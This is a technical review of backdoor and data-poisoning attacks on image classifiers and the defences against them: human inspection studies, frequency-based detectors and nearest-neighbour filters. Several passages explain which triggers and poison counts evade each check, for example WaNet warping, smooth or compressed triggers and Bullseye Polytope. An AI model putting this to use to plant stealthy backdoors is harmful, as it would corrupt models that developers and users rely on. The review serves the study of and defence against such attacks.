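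For the image-only attacks in the CIFAR-10 study, recall was about 14% and the false positive rate 9.13%, which gives

$$d' \approx -1.08 - (-1.33) = 0.25.$$

The same calculation gives about 2.7 for the attack that changed only labels and about 2.6 for the ten that changed both. Extra inspectors would do little to close the gap. If their errors were independent, averaging the impressions of $k$ inspectors would multiply $d'$ by $\sqrt{k}$, so three inspectors would raise 0.25 to about 0.43, and reaching 2.7 would take more than a hundred inspectors per image.

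These values are illustrative because the published rates are pooled. The 9.13% is an average over all 48 inspectors, and the 15 who saw the image-only attacks may have been stricter or more lenient than the rest. If they also rejected 14% of their clean images, their sensitivity was zero. Averaging over people with different cut-offs distorts $d'$ too. For example, two inspectors could both have a $d'$ of 1, with the cautious one catching 16% of poisons and rejecting 2% of clean images, and the suspicious one catching 84% and rejecting 50%. Their pooled rates would give a $d'$ of only about 0.64.

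Zeng and colleagues describe the miss rate of over 86% as close to random guessing, which they put at about 90% because a tenth of the images were poisons. But a random guesser's miss rate depends on the share of images rejected, not the share that are poisons. Someone who rejected 9.13% of images at random would miss 90.87% of the poisons, which happens to be close to the 90% benchmark.

Inspectors who had no original to compare against let most of the Narcissus-style poisons through, even though these poisons were not especially faint. Narcissus changes pixel values by up to twice the amount that participants in the study by Laidlaw and colleagues often noticed in a brief look at larger photographs. A change that people can perceive may therefore still be inconspicuous.

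### The WaNet inspection test

Nguyen and Tran introduced a single-image test without labels. They took 25 traffic signs from GTSRB, a German road-sign dataset, made a backdoored copy of each, and mixed the copies and originals into a set of 50. They taught 40 people how the attack worked and what its images looked like, then asked them whether each image was genuine. They repeated this for five triggers and collected 2,000 answers for each. The triggers included SIG, which adds faint stripes to the image, and ReFool, which adds a fake reflection.

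Their measure is the "fooling rate", the share of wrong answers. The last column of the table adds $d'$, calculated from their rates.

| Trigger | Backdoored images accepted | Genuine images rejected | All answers wrong | $d'$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch | 8.7% | 6.1% | 7.4% | 2.9 |
| Blend | 1.4% | 10.1% | 5.7% | 3.5 |
| SIG | 2.7% | 2.6% | 2.6% | 3.9 |
| ReFool | 2.3% | 13.1% | 7.7% | 3.1 |
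| WaNet | 38.6% | 17.4% | 28.0% | 1.2 |

WaNet's warping was much harder to spot than the older triggers, and comparing them strengthens the test. The same kind of participant caught over 90% of the images with older triggers, so people understood the task and paid attention. They made errors on WaNet because its warping is hard to see.

Nguyen and Tran's stronger claim, that people cannot detect their backdoor images, does not follow from these results. They describe the miss rate of 38.6% as not far from the 50% expected from random selection. But participants rejected only 17.4% of the genuine signs, so if they had been guessing, they would have accepted 82.6% of the backdoored ones, more than twice as many as they did. Overall, 72% of their answers were right, where guessing would give 50%, and their $d'$ was 1.2, well above the zero expected from guessing.

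Two features of the set-up made detection easier. Every sign appeared in both versions, so a participant who remembered the first could compare the second with it. People also know what shape a road sign should be, more so than a frog or a patch of foliage. In the two examples that people caught most often, a round sign was not quite round and a straight edge was slightly curved.

The absence of labels suits WaNet's assumed attacker, whose customers see only triggered inputs.

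### One poisoned image in five

Developers with few photographs sometimes use an image generator to produce extra training images. *Invisible Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks for Generative Data Augmentation* (Xiang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes InvLBA, an attack on this newer source of training data. InvLBA adds a learned trigger to the generator's internal representation of an image partway through generation, and the remaining steps make the trigger less visible. The finished images keep their correct labels.

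The researchers say their human test follows WaNet's, but theirs asks participants to pick the one poisoned image from a group of five. They first briefed 20 participants on what backdoor triggers typically look like. The test used 200 groups from each of three datasets: a small subset of CIFAR-10, a subset of the larger ImageNet photographs, and a collection of car pictures. Participants chose wrongly in 80.78%, 80.43% and 79.45% of cases, respectively. Random guessing would be wrong 80% of the time.

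These percentages can't be compared directly with WaNet's 28%, because guessing would produce 80% errors in the five-image test and 50% in WaNet's. Sensitivity ($d'$) puts both tests on a common scale. A participant with the $d'$ of 1.2 from the WaNet test would pick the right image out of five about 57% of the time, and one with the $d'$ of 0.25 from the CIFAR-10 inspection would do so about 26% of the time. InvLBA's participants were right about 20% of the time, which corresponds to a $d'$ of zero.

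Xiang and colleagues call their result statistically indistinguishable from guessing, but they report no statistical test or confidence interval. Whether they are right depends on how many judgements they collected.

### How many judgements show chance performance

A score near the chance level is not enough, because a small study produces such scores even when people can see the trigger. The study has to be large enough to rule out an advantage that would matter. If people are guessing, the score will fall within

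$$w = 1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

of the chance level $p$ in 95% of studies with $n$ independent judgements. The table shows how many judgements it takes to reach a given margin $w$.

| Margin around chance | Choosing between two images | Choosing among five |
|---|---|---|
| 10 percentage points | 97 | 62 |
| 5 points | 385 | 246 |
| 2 points | 2,401 | 1,537 |
| 1 point | 9,604 | 6,147 |

Scoring five percentage points above chance in a five-way choice corresponds to a $d'$ of about 0.2, a little less than the professional inspectors achieved on image-only poisons. A study therefore needs roughly 250 judgements to exclude even that much skill, and more to be confident of detecting it when it exists.

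The percentages for InvLBA fit 4,000 judgements per dataset, the total if each of 20 participants looked at all 200 groups. (With 200 judgements in total, every score would be a multiple of half a percentage point.) The margin of error for 4,000 judgements is 1.2 points, and all three results are within that margin of chance. Across the three datasets, participants were right in 19.8% of cases, with a margin of 0.7 points. These results support the claim that participants performed at chance, at least for the average participant.

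The average score can hide a participant who is good at finding the poison. If one participant in 20 had always found it, the overall score would have risen to 24%, which the results rule out. If that participant had found it 30% of the time, the score would have risen by only half a percentage point, which is too small a change for the results to rule out. When skill varies, repeated answers from the same person also carry less information than answers from different people. If differences between participants accounted for 2% of the variation in answers, 4,000 judgements from 20 people would carry as much information as about 800 independent ones, and the margin of error would grow to 2.8 percentage points.

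Small studies cannot establish that a trigger escapes notice. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) reports a test on text in which 34 students tried to find the one backdoored passage among five. For one trigger 97.1% succeeded, so the test can expose a conspicuous trigger. For two others the success rate was below the 20% expected from guessing, but with only 34 answers the margin of error is 13 points, so the students may still have been noticeably better than chance.

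### Ratings and identification in Megatron

Gong, Tian and colleagues (2024), in *MEGATRON*, used the side-by-side design to test a clean-label backdoor against vision transformers, networks that process an image as a sequence of patches. The backdoor's poisons work like those of the hidden-trigger attack. The researchers explained the attack to 50 students and faculty members and checked that the participants understood it. The researchers then showed them 80 poisons from four datasets, each beside its original.

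In the first task the original was always on the left, and volunteers rated the similarity of the pair from 1 ("very different") to 5 ("look exactly the same"). More than half of the poisons had an average score above 4.9. If all 50 volunteers rated every pair, at most four of them rated any one of these poisons below 5. In the second task the researchers shuffled the positions and asked which image was malicious. For about half of the poisons, fewer than 48% of the answers were right, which Gong and colleagues compare to random guessing.

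The evidence for any single poison is weak. With fifty answers each, the margin of error is 14 points, so a score of 48% fits a true rate anywhere between 34% and 62%. The full set of 80 poisons is more informative. If volunteers had been guessing, about 44% of the poisons would have scored 48% or less by chance, which is close to the reported half. This doesn't show how noticeable the other half were, and the researchers give those results only as a curve. The result for the lower half would be the same if forty poisons had rates near 50% and the other forty had rates near 90%. The upper half matters more for stealth, because the most noticeable poisons can expose an attacker who plants many.

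The volunteers saw poisoned training images, so their answers help show whether a curator would notice the poison. Gong and colleagues also cite the study as showing that people can hardly see the trigger at the transparency they chose. But that claim is about inputs after training, where the attacker places part of the trigger on the image, and the comparison they describe did not include those inputs.

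Neither this study nor InvLBA's reports a condition in which participants saw a poison they should have caught. Without one, a score at chance could mean that the change was invisible or that participants clicked through quickly. *Silent Branding Attack*, which hides logos in images, repeated its test with logos simply pasted in, to show whether participants notice a crude version of the attack under the same procedure. The paper also put the same questions to GPT-4o, a multimodal AI model, but a model's failure to notice a poisoned image is not evidence that a person would miss it.

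### Resolution, briefing and pay

CIFAR-10 images are less than a centimetre wide on an ordinary monitor unless the software enlarges them, and then they look blocky. An inspector may mistake trigger noise for poor image quality and may have trouble recognising the object. This could partly explain why professionals rejected 9.13% of clean images and accepted one in twelve randomly mislabelled images. Zeng and colleagues leave the effect of resolution and subject for further work. InvLBA's results were at chance on both small and large images, but they cover only one attack on generated images. Generated images contain small flaws, which Xiang and colleagues themselves argue make triggers harder to identify than in photographs.

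The studies also briefed participants differently. WaNet and Megatron told participants how the particular attack worked, and InvLBA told its participants about triggers in general. The account of the CIFAR-10 inspection mentions no instruction in triggers, only the question about the image and its label, which directs attention to the label. None of the four describes practice in which participants learn after each answer whether they were right. People can learn to notice faint cues from such practice, so a test without it measures only what inspectors notice at first. That may still be the right measure for a labelling company, though a defender who knew which attack to expect could train staff on examples.

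Participants in an experiment may also have different incentives from people doing routine work. Someone paid per image has a reason to hurry, while a volunteer who has just been told about the attack has a reason to look closely. The four reports do not give participants' pay or the time they spent on each image, so it is hard to tell how well their results would apply to a labelling firm checking millions of images.

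### Repeated patterns and rare poisons

Participants judged images singly or in small groups, but a curator can view hundreds of images from one class on the same screen. Shafahi and colleagues excluded this situation from their claim. WaNet applies the same warping to every poisoned image, so round signs would be dented in the same place each time, and a curator who saw twenty of them together could not reasonably attribute the dents to damaged signs.

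Averaging images makes a repeated pattern easier to see. If the value at a given pixel varies by about 60 levels from one image to another, that variation shrinks to about 6 levels in the average of 100 images, while a 16-level pattern that all 100 share keeps its full strength. The method fails when most of the images are clean. In a CIFAR-10 class of 5,000 images with 25 poisons, the same pattern would add only 0.08 levels to the average, far below the remaining variation of about 0.85. The curator would first need to find the suspicious group. Averaging reveals less in hidden-trigger poisons, because the trigger does not appear in them.

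The poisons in these experiments were also far more common than in a realistic attack. They made up half of the images in the WaNet and Megatron tests, a fifth in InvLBA's and a tenth in the CIFAR-10 inspection, whereas Narcissus worked on Tiny-ImageNet with only 0.05% of the data poisoned. When poisons are rarer, they make up a smaller share of the images an inspector rejects. If an inspector with the professionals' recall and false positive rate on attacks with wrong labels checked 50,000 images containing 50 poisons, they would catch about 45 poisons and reject about 4,560 clean images, so only about one rejected image in a hundred would be a poison. On image-only attacks, about 7 of some 4,570 rejected images would be poisons.

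Someone inspecting the images would therefore reject a few of the attacker's poisons, but would have little reason to treat them differently from thousands of blurry or odd pictures. Turner and colleagues relied on this when they accepted that a filter might pick out their images.

Studying rare poisons takes a lot of participants' time, because they must look at many clean images for every poison. *SteganoBackdoor* (2025) describes a small test with text. Six doctoral students searched 100 sentences, one of which was poisoned, without knowing how many, if any, were poisoned. Two found it, and the researchers draw no conclusion from such a small test.

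### Who runs the tests

The people who designed the attack ran most of these studies, including the WaNet, Megatron and InvLBA tests and the recent ones on text and logos. They chose the dataset, the trigger strength and the briefing, and in comparisons they also chose the strength of the rival attacks. A fainter Blend trigger would be harder to see, for example, so WaNet's large lead in the table holds for the settings its designers chose.

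The CIFAR-10 inspection comes closest to an outside check, since Zeng and colleagues were proposing a defence and had designed only some of the attacks. But they had an incentive to find that people miss poisons, because that makes an automated defence look more necessary, and three of the five image-only attacks were their own Narcissus variants. The finding that people overlook most correctly labelled poisons still does not depend on Narcissus alone. Even if inspectors missed every Narcissus poison, they must have missed at least 65% on average in the other two attacks for the overall miss rate to exceed 86%.

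A more recent paper, *The Alignment Illusion* (2025), tests its own attack on preference data, the pairs of pictures that people compare when developers tune an image generator. The researchers showed 120 pairs per condition to three annotators each, without telling them which were poisoned. The annotators flagged 0.83% of the disguised poisons and none of the target images whose features the poisons imitate. If 0.83% means one pair in 120, the true rate could be as high as about 4.6%, and the researchers call the evidence limited. In a separate task, the annotators preferred the disguised image to the worse one in 91.67% of pairs. That result supports a different claim, that people would give the poisons the label the attacker wants without any tampering.

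## Frequency analysis of poisoned images

Frequency analysis measures how much of an image's variation is gradual and how much is fine detail. In photographs, most of it is gradual, because neighbouring pixels usually have similar values. Many triggers disturb this pattern even when they are barely visible, so a curator can compare a suspect image with ordinary images without the clean original.

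The check ignores both what an image shows and how it is labeled, so an unaltered image with a wrong label passes. Unlike the feature-space checks in later sections, it needs no model trained on the suspect data. A developer can run it before training, or on each input that a finished model receives.

### The discrete cosine transform

The discrete cosine transform (DCT) rewrites an image as a weighted sum of fixed wave patterns. For one colour channel of $N \times N$ pixels with values $g_{x,y}$, the weight of the pattern with frequency $u$ across and $v$ down is

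$$D_{u,v} = w(u)\,w(v) \sum_{x=0}^{N-1}\sum_{y=0}^{N-1} g_{x,y}\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(x+\tfrac12\right)u\right]\cos\left[\frac{\pi}{N}\left(y+\tfrac12\right)v\right],$$

with $w(0)=\sqrt{1/N}$ and $w(k)=\sqrt{2/N}$ for larger $k$. The pattern with $u=v=0$ is flat, and its weight records the average brightness. As $u$ and $v$ grow the waves get shorter, until the finest pattern almost alternates from one pixel to the next.

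The DCT loses no information, because the pixels can be computed back from the weights. It also preserves energy, the sum of the squared values, so a perturbation has the same l2 norm before and after the transform. The weights show how that energy is divided between coarse and fine patterns.

In a row of eight pixels that brightens evenly from left to right, the longest wave carries 98.8% of the variation and the four shortest together carry about 0.1%. Changing a single pixel in a uniform row creates a sudden jump, which is a sum of waves of every length, so the four shortest waves carry half of the change's energy, averaged over the eight possible positions.

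Whole photographs resemble the first row. Their energy falls roughly with the square of the frequency, so patterns twice as fine carry about a quarter of the energy.

### Where triggers leave fine detail

In *Rethinking the Backdoor Attacks' Triggers*, Zeng, Park and colleagues (2021) computed average discrete cosine transform (DCT) weights for clean images and for images with eight triggers. The triggers were the white square from BadNets, a watermark and a square from an attack that modifies an already trained model, a faintly blended Hello Kitty picture, a natural image used as a patch, two patterns optimised to be hard to see, and facial features made by an image generator. They tested seven triggers on CIFAR-10 and six on PubFig, a collection of celebrity faces. In every case, the triggered images had much larger high-frequency weights than the clean ones.

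The DCT is linear, so adding a trigger to an image adds the trigger's weights to the image's weights. A patch has hard edges, which need short waves, so it contributes short-wave weights to the image.

Patterns spread over the whole image can be harder to see but still leave a trace in the high frequencies. Suppose the pixel values of a 32 × 32 photograph vary by about 60 levels and its energy falls with the square of the frequency. If an attacker blends in a random pattern at 20% strength, the photograph contributes a weight of about 550 to the coarsest waves and the pattern about 15. At the finest scale, the photograph contributes only about 12, while the pattern still contributes about 15.

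The high-frequency traces in the Hello Kitty blend are more likely to come from the cartoon's sharp outlines than from blending itself. Zeng and colleagues attribute them to mixing two unrelated images, which could make neighbouring pixels differ more. That cannot be the whole reason, because blending two ordinary photographs takes a weighted average of their DCT coefficients, which still shrink towards high frequencies as they do in both photographs. An attacker who blended in a soft photograph would probably leave less for this check to find.

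### A detector trained on imitation triggers

Zeng and colleagues wanted a detector that needed no knowledge of the attack. They altered a copy of each clean image by adding a white rectangle, a coloured rectangle, random noise or a random shadow, or by faintly blending in another image from the dataset. They then trained a small network to distinguish the DCT coefficients of clean images from those of altered ones. The training data contained none of the real triggers.

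Averaged over 20 combinations of trigger and dataset, the detector flagged 98.5% of triggered images. The same approach on raw pixels flagged 1.38% of BadNets images on CIFAR-10 and none of the images with one of the optimised patterns. Pixels and discrete cosine transform (DCT) coefficients hold the same information, so the transform helps only by making triggers easier for a small network to detect.

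The plain white square was the hardest trigger to detect on CIFAR-10, at 90.5%. The square has no detail inside its edges, and a tiny image has few high-frequency coefficients to represent those edges.

The headline average leaves out false positives. The last column of the table shows how many clean images the detector flagged, calculated from the accuracy that Zeng and colleagues report on test sets that were half clean and half triggered. GTSRB is the German road-sign dataset and TSRD is a Chinese one.

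| Detector's training images | Test images | Triggered images flagged, by trigger | Clean images flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10 | 90.5–100% | 2.3% |
| GTSRB | GTSRB | 92.6–100% | 12% |
| CIFAR-10 | GTSRB | 96.2–100% | 63% |
| CIFAR-10, then tuned on GTSRB | GTSRB | 45.7–100% | 9–17% |
| CIFAR-10 | TSRD | 86.4–100% | 76% |
| CIFAR-10, then tuned on TSRD | TSRD | 84.0–99.9% | 25% |

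The high detection rates for triggered images in the third and fifth rows are misleading, because the detector flagged most road signs, poisoned or not. Road signs have a different spectrum from the animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. Tuning the detector on 100 clean images of the new kind, plus altered copies, substantially reduced false alarms, but on GTSRB it also cut detection of the Hello Kitty blend from 96% to 46%.

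The check requires the defender to have clean images that resemble the suspect ones. These images must contain no poisons. In the META-SIFT experiments, Zeng and colleagues found that a single poison among 100 was enough to defeat the detector.

### Unusual images that nobody poisoned

The road signs illustrate a general weakness of the detector, which measures how much an image differs from its reference images. Unpoisoned images can differ from them too. Screenshots, cartoons and pages of text have many hard edges. Shrinking a large photograph packs its detail into fewer pixels, and enlarging a small one leaves the finest weights near zero.

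Generated images are a growing source of false alarms. The 2025 review *Methods and Trends in Detecting AI-Generated Images* describes the DCT as a tool for finding compression artefacts and inconsistencies in synthetic pictures. A flagged image in a scraped dataset might therefore contain a trigger, have been re-saved, or come from an image generator, and the DCT weights alone may not be enough to tell which.

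Triggers may also be harder to detect in varied photographs. *Detecting Backdoors During the Inference Stage Based on Corruption Robustness Consistency* (2023), which proposes a rival detector, ran the frequency detector's official code on seven attacks and five datasets. It reports the AUROC, the probability that the detector scores a random triggered image as more suspicious than a random clean one (0.5 is chance). For the BadNets patch, the AUROC was 0.989 on CIFAR-10, about 0.7 on Tiny-ImageNet and 0.526 on ImageNet200, a set of larger photographs. Image size alone can't explain the drop, because Zeng and colleagues had caught 97% of such patches on large pictures of faces. Faces resemble one another more than ImageNet's photographs do, so a patch probably stands out less in the more varied set. Blended triggers stayed easy to detect on every dataset, with an AUROC of at least 0.96.

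### Triggers with little fine detail

The 98.5% figure reflects the attacks of 2021, when few attackers had reason to control a trigger's spectrum. In the same paper, Zeng and colleagues computed a smooth trigger by searching for a pattern that pushes images towards one class and filtering out its fine detail during the search. Poisoning 10% of CIFAR-10 with this trigger gave an attack success rate of 97.25%. Triggers they made by only blurring random patches and natural images averaged 75.54%.

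On GTSRB, the original detector flagged 55% of images with the smooth trigger, a far lower rate than on the older triggers. Retraining helped, but the gain depended on the training images. After tuning on images with one blurred pattern, the detector recognised that pattern with 95.67% accuracy but failed on the others. After tuning on the optimised smooth trigger, it reached 82.49% accuracy on that trigger and flagged 89.37% of images with unseen blurred patterns. Zeng and colleagues explain that the optimised trigger lies closest to clean images, so a boundary that excludes it also excludes the cruder patterns.

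In the 2023 rerun, the detector's AUROC against the low-frequency attack was between 0.83 and 0.96, even though the attack was meant to escape it. The detector's scores still ranked most triggered images above clean ones, and the misses were partly due to the fixed cut-off. But a defender would have to find a better cut-off without examples of the unknown trigger.

WaNet is harder to detect. Across the datasets and networks in the rerun, the AUROC for its warped images ranged from 0.43 to 0.66, which is close to guessing. Warping slightly moves the picture's own content without adding a separate pattern, and none of the five imitation triggers resembles it. Warping also tends to soften an image a little, because it recomputes pixels between their old positions, so a check could look for missing fine detail instead. *DE-FIVE* (2026), a detector for malicious images in prompts to AI models,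 uses the ratio of fine to coarse energy. This ratio typically drops when an attacker's changes smooth the image, but it is also low in out-of-focus photographs.

Later attackers deliberately limited their high-frequency traces. In *3S-Attack*, Yin, Arnaboldi and colleagues (2025) altered only about 1–5% of an image's DCT coefficients, in an irregular pattern, and capped the change to each pixel. They then trained a detector of the 2021 type and tested it on their attack and five others.

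| Attack | Flagged on GTSRB | Flagged on Animal10 |
|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 99.08% |
| BppAttack | 98.87% | 99.44% |
| WaNet | 6.11% | 4.36% |
| 3S-Attack | 1.46% | 0.98% |

The detector flagged 1.46% of the clean road signs, the same rate as for 3S-Attack, so it could not tell the two apart on that dataset. On GTSRB, it caught BppAttack but not WaNet, even though BppAttack's images were much closer to the originals by SSIM (0.943 versus 0.759, as measured by Yin and colleagues).

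The attackers ran these tests themselves, on a detector they trained with a limited set of patterns and did not retrain on their new trigger. The smooth-trigger experiments suggest that retraining could restore some of the detector's ability to spot poisoned images. A method that clusters the trained network's internal activations still exposed the target class of 3S-Attack on both datasets.

Some newer defences apply the transform to the model instead of the data. *ProtegoFed* (2026), a defence for language models, takes the DCT of each training example's gradient, which describes how the example would change the model's weights. Poisoned examples may separate from clean ones there even if their content looks ordinary. This is less convenient than checking images, because computing gradients requires a model and a great deal of processing for every example.

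### Compression

JPEG files store each block of an image as DCT coefficients and save space by rounding off those for fine detail, which viewers hardly miss. Compression therefore erodes many triggers as well as the evidence that a frequency detector relies on.

Li, Chen and Chen (2026), in *Backdoor Attacks under Lossy Compression*, compressed both poisoned and clean images before training, as happens to most pictures shared on the web. With a compression program based on a neural network, success rates on CIFAR-10 fell to 44% for BppAttack and 13% for FTrojan, which places its trigger directly in the frequency weights, while WaNet's was 78%. On GTSRB, the clean-label attack Narcissus reached 17%. Li and colleagues observe that clean-label triggers are especially fragile because they are typically tiny, high-frequency perturbations. An attack reported as stealthy on uncompressed files may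 therefore fail on the compressed copies that developers download.

Attackers can adapt to compression too. *Checkerboard* (2026) presents a clean-label trigger whose default pattern alternates from pixel to pixel. Removing the highest-frequency DCT coefficients or compressing heavily weakened this trigger, but a coarser version survived much better. Such filtering therefore works mainly against one choice of trigger frequency.

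Li and colleagues used compression itself as the trigger, compressing some regions of a poisoned image more heavily than others in a checkerboard pattern. In a human test modelled on WaNet's, people answered wrongly 52.4% of the time, about the rate expected from guessing. A simple linear detector, trained on frequency measurements of images with the same pattern, reached a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on triggered and clean images) of 71%. With a coarser pattern, it reached 86.9%.

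The detector did much worse on patterns it wasn't trained on. The version trained on the finer pattern scored 60.5% on the coarser one and 52.5% on a compressed version of FTrojan, where guessing would score 50%. Li and colleagues caution that one linear detector's failures don't show that the attacks would resist a detector adapted to them.

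## Nearest-neighbour checks in feature space

Unlike frequency analysis, a nearest-neighbour check uses an image's label, comparing it with the labels of the training images whose features are most similar. This suits triggerless clean-label attacks. Their labels look right to a person, but many of them work by giving an image the features of a different class.

### Why feature collision leaves a trace

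Feature collision, the method used in Poison Frogs, moves the features $f(x)$ of a poison $x$ towards the features $f(x_t)$ of the target, while a penalty on pixel changes keeps the poison close to its base image. The search alternates between a step that brings the features closer to the target's and a step that pulls the pixels part of the way back to the base image.

In their dog-and-fish experiment, Shafahi and colleagues stopped the search once the poison was within 3 units of the target in feature space, or after 1,000 rounds. They chose 3 because it was the smallest distance between any two training images. For any training image $z$, the triangle inequality gives

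$$\Big|\, \|f(x) - f(z)\|_2 - \|f(x_t) - f(z)\|_2 \,\Big| \le \|f(x) - f(x_t)\|_2.$$

A poison within 3 units of a fish in feature space has much the same neighbours as the fish, because their distances to any training image differ by at most 3 units. If the network represents the fish well, most of those neighbours are other fish, yet the poison is labelled "dog". The attacker can't avoid this mismatch by leaving the poison among the dogs, because training on it then wouldn't push the network to reclassify the fish.

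The convex polytope attack lets the poisons lie farther from the target. Zhu and colleagues place several poisons around the target so that its features are a weighted average of theirs. The network's final layer computes each class score as a weighted sum of features, so the target's scores are the same weighted average of the poisons' scores. If training makes the layer classify every poison as a ship, it must also classify the target, a frog, as a ship.

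The same reasoning shows that the attacker must move at least one poison out of its class. If all the poisons lay on the ship side of the boundary that the network had learned from clean data, their average would lie there too, and the network would already have classified the frog as a ship. But the other poisons could in principle stay among the ships, where a nearest-neighbour check would pass them.

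The check also needs features from a network that has not trained on the suspect images, because end-to-end training can move a poison's features back among those of its own class, removing the mismatch.

### The Deep k-NN filter

Peri, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Deep k-NN Defense Against Clean-label Data Poisoning Attacks*, turned this mismatch into a filter that runs before training:

1. Pass every training image through a network and record its features in the layer before the output.
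2. For each image, find the $k$ training images whose features are closest in straight-line distance.
3. Count the labels of these neighbours and find the commonest.
4. Drop the image if its own label is not the commonest, and train on the images that remain.

Suppose an attacker plants five poisoned ships around a frog in feature space. All five carry the label "ship", and ordinary frogs surround them.

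With $k = 3$, a poison's three nearest neighbours may all be other poisons. The vote is then three to none for "ship", which matches the poison's label, so the filter keeps it. All five poisons can pass the filter this way.

With $k = 10$, a poison can have at most four other poisons among its neighbours, so at least six are frogs. The majority label is therefore "frog", and the filter drops the poison.

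Each of $n$ poisons can get at most $n - 1$ votes from the others, so the remaining $k - (n - 1)$ neighbours outvote them once $k$ is greater than $2(n - 1)$. Peri and colleagues recommend the slightly stricter rule that $k$ should exceed $2n$. The stricter rule matters if a program counts each image as its own neighbour. With five poisons and $k = 10$, the vote would then be five to five, and the published algorithm keeps an image whose label ties for most common.

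This count assumes that all the other neighbours belong to one class. If the other six were three frogs, two cats and a deer, "ship" would win with four votes. Peri and colleagues found that neighbourhoods usually contained only two classes, the poisons' and the target's, because the features of CIFAR-10 images cluster well by class.

### Results on feature collision and convex polytope

For feature collision, the researchers made 16 sets of 50 CIFAR-10 poisons with a faint overlay of the target, as in the original end-to-end attack. They computed features with a small network trained on clean data and set $k$ to 5,000, the number of images in each class. For the convex polytope attack, they imitated a developer who trains a network on 48,000 images and then adapts it with 500 new ones, 50 per class. They made 102 sets of five poisons, tested them on eight network designs and set $k$ to 50.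 In both experiments, they counted only the sets that fooled the undefended model.

The table compares the nearest-neighbour vote with three simpler filters. The class-centroid filter averages the features of each class and removes a fixed share of the images farthest from that average. The one-class SVM draws a boundary around the bulk of each class's features and removes the images outside it. The third filter removes images at random, as a control.

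| Filter | Feature-collision poisons removed | Clean images removed | Convex-polytope poisons removed | Clean images removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deep k-NN | 799 of 800 | 0.6% | 510 of 510 | 4.3% |
| Class centroid | 395 of 800 | 1.0% | 509 of 510 | 9.1% |
| One-class SVM | 168 of 800 | 1.0% | 114 of 510 | 7.1% |
| Random removal | 84 of 800 | 10.0% | 47 of 510 | 10.0% |

Deep k-NN stopped every attack in both experiments. Most of the images it discarded were clean, about 300 for every 50 feature-collision poisons and about 21 for every five convex-polytope poisons. Accuracy hardly fell, with the small network scoring 74.6% on the ordinary test images after filtering, about the same as without poisons in the original study.

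Peri and colleagues were surprised that the centroid filter did so much better on the convex polytope attack. Class size may explain part of the difference, because a few displaced images stand out more easily in a small class. In the feature-collision experiment, the filter removed 1% of each class, or 50 images out of 5,000. To catch all 50 poisons, it would have had to rank them as more unusual than every clean frog. In the convex polytope experiment, each class had only 50 images, five of the ships were poisons, and the number of images the filter removed is consistent with a limit of five per class.

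In both cases the limit on how many images the filter could remove from the poisoned class equalled the number of poisons. A real defender wouldn't know that number, and if the limit is set lower, some poisons will survive. Deep k-NN has no such limit and can remove any number of images, as long as $k$ is large enough.

Random removal stopped 33.2% of the convex polytope attacks, slightly more than the one-class SVM (29.9%), while catching only 9% of the poisons. These attacks use so few poisons that losing one can break them. A fall in the attack success rate after filtering is therefore weak evidence that the filter can recognise poisons, and the number of poisons removed is a better measure.

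### Choosing k, and classes of unequal size

A defender who doesn't know how many poisons to expect can't apply the rule $k > 2n$, so Peri and colleagues varied $k$ in the experiment with 50 images per class and five poisons. The defence's best results began at $k = 10$, which is twice the number of poisons and the threshold in the rule. From $k = 50$ it stopped the attack on all eight networks.

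Very large values of $k$ make the filter remove clean images. When $k$ exceeds twice the class size, a ship's neighbourhood may include every image of two classes, ships and frogs. With 50 images per class, the ship then has 50 frogs but only 49 other ships as neighbours, so the filter removes it. Test accuracy dipped slightly once $k$ passed twice the class size and fell sharply beyond four times. Peri and colleagues recommend a value between one and two times the class size, which gave the best balance between catching poisons and keeping clean images.

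This advice assumes classes of equal size. If the target's class is small, it may have too few images to outvote the poisons. The researchers tested this by removing frogs from the training set while keeping $k$ at 100. The defence began to fail when the frog class was less than 70% the size of the other classes, or fewer than 35 images against 50. Five poisons alone can't outvote 35 frogs, but a neighbourhood of 100 also includes at least 65 other images. If enough of those are ordinary ships, "ship" becomes the most common label.

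They fix this by copying the images of each smaller class until all classes are the same size, then running the filter. Each remaining frog image then gets several votes. With copying, the defence worked almost perfectly at every level of imbalance they tried, and accuracy improved by up to 8% at the most unequal sizes. A smaller $k$ might also have helped, but the experiment held $k$ fixed.

### More poisons, and targets that belong to no class

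Aghakhani, Meng and colleagues (2020), in *Bullseye Polytope*, strengthened the convex polytope attack and tested the new version against the same filters. The original attack stops adjusting the poisons once the target lies anywhere inside the region they enclose, so the target often ends up near the edge. Another network represents the images slightly differently, which can push the target outside. Bullseye Polytope gives all the poisons equal weight, which keeps the target near the centre.

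The researchers again used 500 images, 50 per class, with ships as poisons and frogs as targets. The table gives averages over 50 targets and eight networks.

| $k$ | Poisons removed, of 5 | Attack success | Poisons removed, of 10 | Attack success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | – | 42.5% | – | 57.8% |
| 1 | 3.2 | 20.5% | 4.3 | 49.3% |
| 2 | 2.4 | 24.8% | 2.7 | 51.8% |
| 10 | 5.0 | 0% | 6.5 | 26.5% |
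| 18 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 22 | 5.0 | 0% | 9.9 | 0.3% |

The filter worked fully at $k = 10$ with five poisons and at about $k = 20$ with ten, as the counting rule predicts. Raising $k$ from 1 to 2 made the filter worse, probably because it keeps an image when the votes of the image's two neighbours tie.

Bullseye Polytope resisted small values of $k$ much better than the original convex polytope attack did. With ten poisons and $k = 10$, it succeeded in 26.5% of cases, against 2.3% for the original. It was also much faster, making ten poisons in about seven minutes on a graphics processor, while the original needed about ten hours. The speed matters because every additional poison is another vote for the wrong label.

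The class-centroid filter worked less well against larger numbers of poisons. It had to remove 10% of the images to stop five poisons and nearly 20% to stop ten. With 25 poisons, removing 40% of the dataset lowered the attack success rate only from 75% to 70%. By then poisons made up half of the ship class and had shifted the average from which the filter measured distances. Each clean ship the filter removed also gave the remaining poisons more influence on training.

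Aghakhani and colleagues found that the nearest-neighbour vote missed most of the poisons when they outnumbered the images in the target's true class. Changing $k$ cannot make up for the shortage of images in that class. The copying remedy might supply the missing votes, but the researchers did not test it.

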